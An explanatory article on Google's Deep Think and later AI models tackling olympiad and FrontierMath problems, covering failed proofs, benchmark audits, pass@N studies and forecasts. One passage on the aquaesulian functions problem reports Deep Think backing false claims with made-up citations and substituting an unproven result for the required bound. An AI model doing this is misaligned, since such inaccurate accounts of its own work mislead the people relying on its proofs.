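The task is to find the smallest integer *c* such that, for any function of this kind, the sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values as *r* varies. The problem is hard because a solver never knows which of the two equations holds for a given pair, so every step of a proof has to cover both.

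The answer is *c* = 2. Chen gives the example *f*(*x*) = ⌊2*x*⌋ − *x*, where ⌊2*x*⌋ means 2*x* rounded down to a whole number. The first equation holds whenever the fractional part of 2*x* is at least as large as that of 2*y*, and the second holds in the opposite case, so the function qualifies. The sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is 0 at *r* = 0 and −1/3 − 2/3 = −1 at *r* = 1/3, so it takes two values.

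We still have to prove that a third value is impossible. We write *x* → *y* when the first equation holds for that pair. Then for any two numbers, either *x* → *y* or *y* → *x*, and always *x* → *x*. The proof has three steps.

1. No two numbers have the same value of *f*. Suppose *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*) and *a* → *b*. Then *f*(*a*) + *b* = *f*(*a* + *f*(*b*)) = *f*(*a* + *f*(*a*)) = *f*(*a*) + *a*, so *a* = *b*.
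2. Suppose *s* → *r*, and apply the definition to the pair *s* + *f*(*r*) and −*r*. One of the two equations, combined with step 1, gives *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) = 0. The other gives *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) = *f*(*f*(*s*)) − *s*.
3. Take two numbers *a* and *b* whose sums are both nonzero, with *a* → *b*. Since *a* → *a* as well, step 2 makes both sums equal to *f*(*f*(*a*)) − *a*. There is therefore at most one nonzero value, and with zero that makes two.

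The proof is short, but the choice of pair in step 2 is very hard to anticipate. In nine of its ten attempts, Deep Think answered *c* = 1, claiming that the sum is always zero. In the tenth, it found a function that gives two values, a real achievement. It then made up a slightly different result in place of the upper bound, wrote that it could only assume this was enough, and briefly switched to Thai.

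Some of the other attempts contained partial progress. Deep Think proved that *f*(0) = 0, that *f* is a bijection on the rational numbers, and that −*f*(−*f*(*x*)) = *x*. Epoch AI described these as standard things to check, and Deep Think never got beyond them to the sum itself. It also tried to prove two false properties, *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) and *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*, sometimes with made-up citations. Either one would lead to the wrong answer by making the sum always zero. The first makes the sum equal to *f*(0), and the second is equivalent to the sum always being zero, given the properties Deep Think had already proved. Chen's example refutes both, so checking them against that function would have exposed the mistake.

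AlphaProof, another AI system, had already solved this problem in 2024 with a proof in the formal language Lean, and *ImProver 2* (2026) reprints it with the answer 2. Luong and Lockhart (2025) recalled in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that people first had to translate the problems into formal language and that the computation took two to three days. Burnham found the proof correct but uninspiring, with long casework that no human would want to read. He thought the problem might be within Deep Think's reach because the model had trained on data from AlphaProof, but that data evidently was not enough.

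### What the failures show

Both problems and Chen's full solutions were public by the end of July 2024, before Deep Think's knowledge cutoff, so the model may have seen them in training. Burnham therefore decided in advance that a correct solution would show only that the model could reproduce a known result. A failure is more informative because it can't be attributed to unfamiliarity with the problem. Exposure might also account for the four correct answers to the snail problem, if the model faintly remembered the number 3 and built an argument around it. The model does not seem to have looked anything up. The olympiad coined the word "aquaesulian" from the Roman name for Bath, where the 2024 contest took place, so a web search for the word would have found the problem.

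We can't infer from the two failures what share of hard olympiad problems Deep Think would have failed. Burnham picked these problems because he and others had already studied how models handle them, and models had mostly done badly. He concluded only that at least some medium-to-hard problems were out of reach for this version.

There seems to be no published test of 2026 language models on these two problems. Such a test would now be weak evidence, since the solutions have been online for more than two years. Results on newer problems are better evidence, and they suggest rapid improvement with some weak spots. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the field of the snail problem. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 65.4%, and none of the ten solved problem 6 from 2025. *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues,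 2025) describes how GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had solved that problem together in December 2025, but with human guidance.

In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved full marks on that year's IMO, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Xiaohongshu's model did so under the olympiad's official grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The investor Deedy Das reported that four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored 42 out of 42 when he tested them on the problems. The best of these systems could probably solve the Turbo problem too.

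### The flagstones

The last failure Burnham describes is on a much easier problem, from GSM8K, an old set of grade-school word problems. A company has to deliver 80 flagstones in a single trip. Each stone weighs 75 pounds, and each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The company needs four trucks, because each can take only 26 whole stones (1,950 pounds), so three trucks would leave two stones behind. Deep Think answered three, which is the total weight of 6,000 pounds divided by 2,000 and would be correct only if the stones could be split.

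Burnham compared this to the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks people questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The model's mistake is similar, but its cause may be different. Most problems of this type do end with a plain division, so a model trained on thousands of them could easily stop there. The wording may not have been a deliberate trick, though Burnham reasonably expected an answer of three to come with a warning about overloading.

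He found the problem among the few that leading models still got wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already known to fail it, so it can't be used to estimate how often Deep Think makes such mistakes. It does show that extra computation had not removed them all, which matters to anyone who would trust the model with easy steps because it can do hard ones.

### Burnham's verdict

In July 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called current AI a "jagged intelligence", very good at some things, badly flawed at others, and lacking creativity. Burnham thought this description fitted Deep Think's mathematics. He was impressed by its knowledge and long calculations, but found its creativity limited and its proofs unreliable on the harder problems of a contest for school students.

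The evidence on creativity is weaker than the rest. It rests largely on the snail problem, since the aquaesulian functions problem tests intricate reasoning at least as much, and the problem authors' creativity ratings barely predicted where the model failed. Deep Think may also have missed the staircase in the snail problem, which is set on a grid, because it lacks spatial intuition. Burnham had observed this weakness in language models, and that the gold-level models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step in problem 1 of 2025 that a person can see.

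Burnham also noted that he had not tested whether Deep Think could make interesting conjectures, generalise known results, or apply a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. He thought evaluators would have to develop new methods to find out.

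## How did the result fit the trend, and what had forecasters expected?

Deep Think's 29% on Tiers 1–3 was a narrow record. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% at its high-effort setting on Epoch's scaffold, a gap well within the margin of error. At medium effort it scored 25%, but it had overrun the scaffold's token limit on 3% of the problems. Burnham raised the limit tenfold, and Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 then reached 29% too. (The overruns can hardly account for the whole rise, so the 25% was probably also a slightly unlucky run.)

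Deep Think's Tier 4 record lasted only days. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy on the same problems through their web apps, where both had search and code execution, as Deep Think did. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems and Deep Think five, a difference Epoch described as not statistically significant. Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer than either.

| Date | System | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
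| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | v1 | 29% | 10% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | – | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 38% | 19% |
| End of 2025 | Best of any model | v1 | 40.7% | – |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | v1 | – | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% |
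| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 97.6% |

Scores rose quickly after Deep Think. About six weeks later, Gemini 3 Pro, Google's next standard model, beat it by nine points on Tiers 1–3. Gemini 3 Pro had a larger token budget but no web search, and Epoch AI marked ten of its problems wrong only because the API kept failing.

OpenAI's access to most of the solutions does not seem to explain its models' record scores. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, scoring 55% on them and 25% on the others. On Tiers 1–3 it did worse on the held-out problems, scoring 42% on them and 52% on the others, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically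 significant.

Some of the later successes resembled Deep Think's. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, said that models had solved two of his problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

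By September 2026, a model had solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in v2. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. That problem was also Pantone's, and this time he found the solution quite close to his own.

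### How much of the jump was correction?

Between March and June 2026 the record on Tiers 1–3 rose from 50% to 87%, but Epoch also replaced v1 with v2 in that time. No model in the table has scores on both versions, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of the new version from improvement in the models. The counts of corrected problems do put some limits on how much of the rise could come from the new version.

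On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems. The audit later removed seven problems and corrected twelve. If all 18 of the problems it solved were sound, and it would also have solved all twelve corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. Claude Fable 5 solved 36, so at least six problems of its lead reflect real progress, allowing for chance in a single run. The same generous assumptions would raise Google's AI co-mathematician from 23 problems to 35, almost level with Fable 5. The audit's changes could therefore explain nearly all of the rise from May to June.

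Tiers 1–3 had far more errors, so the limits are looser. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 of the 290 private problems, which is 87% of the roughly 166 that were probably sound. Fable 5 also scored 87% on v2. GPT-5.4 Pro may have been just as good on the problems with correct answer keys, but it would have been well behind if many of the flaws didn't affect the grading. Epoch AI found generally higher scores on v2, which confirms that the corrections account for some of the difference but doesn't show how much.

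### What 32 attempts could reach

A single run doesn't show which problems a model could solve with more tries. Eight days after the Deep Think report, Burnham published a study of pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N runs. Some earlier experiments had found that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so every doubling of N adds the same amount. If that held for FrontierMath, a model could solve every problem given enough runs.

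Burnham ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3 with the larger token budget. He also had 16 ChatGPT Agent runs that OpenAI had conducted and Epoch had graded.

| Runs (N) | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

The gains shrank. The first doubling added 5.4 points to GPT-5's score and the last added 1.5, with each gain about one point smaller than the one before. Extending the pattern gives half a point for the next doubling, from 32 runs to 64, and nothing afterwards, so Burnham guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. As a check, he picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them. (He had meant to use the high-effort setting, but a bug gave him medium. He doubted that this changed the conclusion.)

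Burnham then pooled all 127 of Epoch's runs, which together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Deep Think's single run solved two problems that no other model had solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs together contributed one such problem. But models from different companies mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups into which he sorted the runs.

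ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Burnham credited web search, which he thought no other model in the pool had. Deep Think also had search, which weakens his explanation but doesn't refute it, because Deep Think was run only once and ChatGPT Agent 16 times.

Burnham estimated a ceiling for the whole pool by adding the gains that further runs might bring. He added seven points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together, bringing the total to 64%, and six for all the other models, bringing it to 70%. He assumed that these gains would not overlap, so the true ceiling was probably lower. He then set aside 10% of the benchmark as possibly faulty, which left about 20% of the problems as sound ones that the models of the time could not solve.

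The audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which is 43%, not 10%. Added to the 70% ceiling, that exceeds 100%, so the remaining 20% could disappear entirely. Wrong answer keys would also produce the flattening that Burnham saw, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer that doesn't match the key, however many times it retries. Many of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed another 100 times may have had wrong answer keys.

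About 57% of the problems were sound, and models had between them solved 57%. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because some of the flawed problems must have been solvable as they stood, for instance where most readers would resolve an ambiguity in the same way. It therefore doesn't show that the models had solved every sound problem.

Even without the errors, Burnham could not tell a problem that GPT-5 would never solve from one it would solve very rarely. His example was a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Burnham would still count such a problem as within reach.

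He also suggested using the pool to tell whether later models had become more reliable, gaining mainly on problems that some model had already solved, or more capable, gaining on new ones. On Tier 4, the gains were mostly on previously solved problems, at least for a while. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, 11 of which had been solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, only one of which no model had solved before.

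### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year. The median prediction among the 353 respondents was 40%. That still looked rather high in October, when Deep Think set its record of 29%, but the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%.

The forecasters were mostly people who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress. Their accuracy was partly luck. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and the survey's organisers updated the figure they showed to respondents. Anson Ho, who analysed the results for Epoch AI, found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. If he meant proportions of the final score, those medians were about 28% and 45%. The overall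 median was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts from people who had not seen o3's score with forecasts from people who overreacted to it.

The o3 figure was also a poor starting point. It came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but Epoch's evaluations decided the outcome, and the highest score Epoch measured for o3 was about 18.7%. Forecasters who started from 25% needed to predict a rise of 16 points to be right, while the rise on Epoch's measurements was 22 points.

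The respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 76.5% of the 132 valid ranges contained it.

Ho's own forecast was less accurate. In May 2025 he predicted that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he later wrote that even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so one might expect a model that could handle most graduate-level problems to score around 75%.

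He gave two reasons why his forecast missed. The tiers do not separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem with an informal argument. He had also read too much into o3's jump from 2% to about 25% within a month or so of the benchmark's release.

The later audit suggests a third reason. The best model of 2025 scored 40.7%, or 118 problems. If all 118 were among the 166 or so sound problems, it solved 71% of those it could fairly be expected to solve, which is close to Ho's 75%. That assumption is the most favourable to Ho, but his reasoning about the tiers may have been better than he concluded.

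### Forecasts for 2026

In a report on what AI might look like in 2030, Epoch projected that AI would score 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. In October 2025, Burnham thought this was plausible because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once and might only need to become more reliable.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on v2 in June, well above the projected 70%. On v1, the record in March was 50%, 20 points short with three months left. Strictly speaking, the projection should be judged on v1, the version Epoch made it for, but v2 is a better, though easier, test of what Epoch meant to predict, which was what models could do. Because 43% of the v1 problems were faulty, a score of 70% would have required matching the answer key on many faulty problems.

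Forecasts for Tier 4 were too low. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a play-money prediction market on the best result by the end of 2026. In May 2026, its traders gave a 57% chance to a score between 60% and 80%. They gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The market's rules allow an updated version of Tier 4 to decide the outcome if its difficulty is comparable, so v2 will probably count. Traders therefore had to forecast the benchmark's repair as well as the models' progress. A score above 90% was nearly impossible on v1 because 19 of the 50 problems had errors. Even so, traders gave a score in the eighties a 12% chance, which shows that most of them did not expect models to solve nearly all of Tier 4 within the year.

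Mathematicians' longer-range forecasts were further off. 量子位 recalls that Terence Tao, after seeing some of the research-level problems in 2024, thought the hardest of the original three tiers might hold AI up for several years. Epoch once suggested on its page of sample problems that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades, but the last of them was solved after 14 months.

### Unsolved problems as a test

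A benchmark with an answer key can contain only problems that somebody has already solved. Epoch had therefore begun a second collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of questions that mathematicians want answered. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them when Epoch first tested it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then got it to solve one that Epoch had rated "moderately interesting". After Epoch adapted its scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes solve the problem too, so GPT-5.4 Pro's initial failure was partly due to how Epoch had posed it.

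By the summer of 2026, AI companies were announcing solutions to well-known open problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, which he said Claude Fable 5 had found. These results were far beyond anything Deep Think had done, but they do not show how often AI attempts succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. The companies also rarely disclose what the attempts cost or how much people guided the model.

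Epoch's remedy was a fixed list of 68 problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems, chose ones that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered both significant and hard. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has to write its proof in Lean, where a computer checks every step, so Epoch needs no answer key and a model gets no credit for a lucky guess.

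Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results on the benchmark's 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two (3%), and four other models, including Claude Fable 5, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, for as little as $47, and another in only one of three attempts.

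The score is low partly because proofs must be written in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model might find the idea for a proof and still run out of money while writing it in Lean.

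By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems on the list already had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI, which had released more than 700 proofs that month.

In November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
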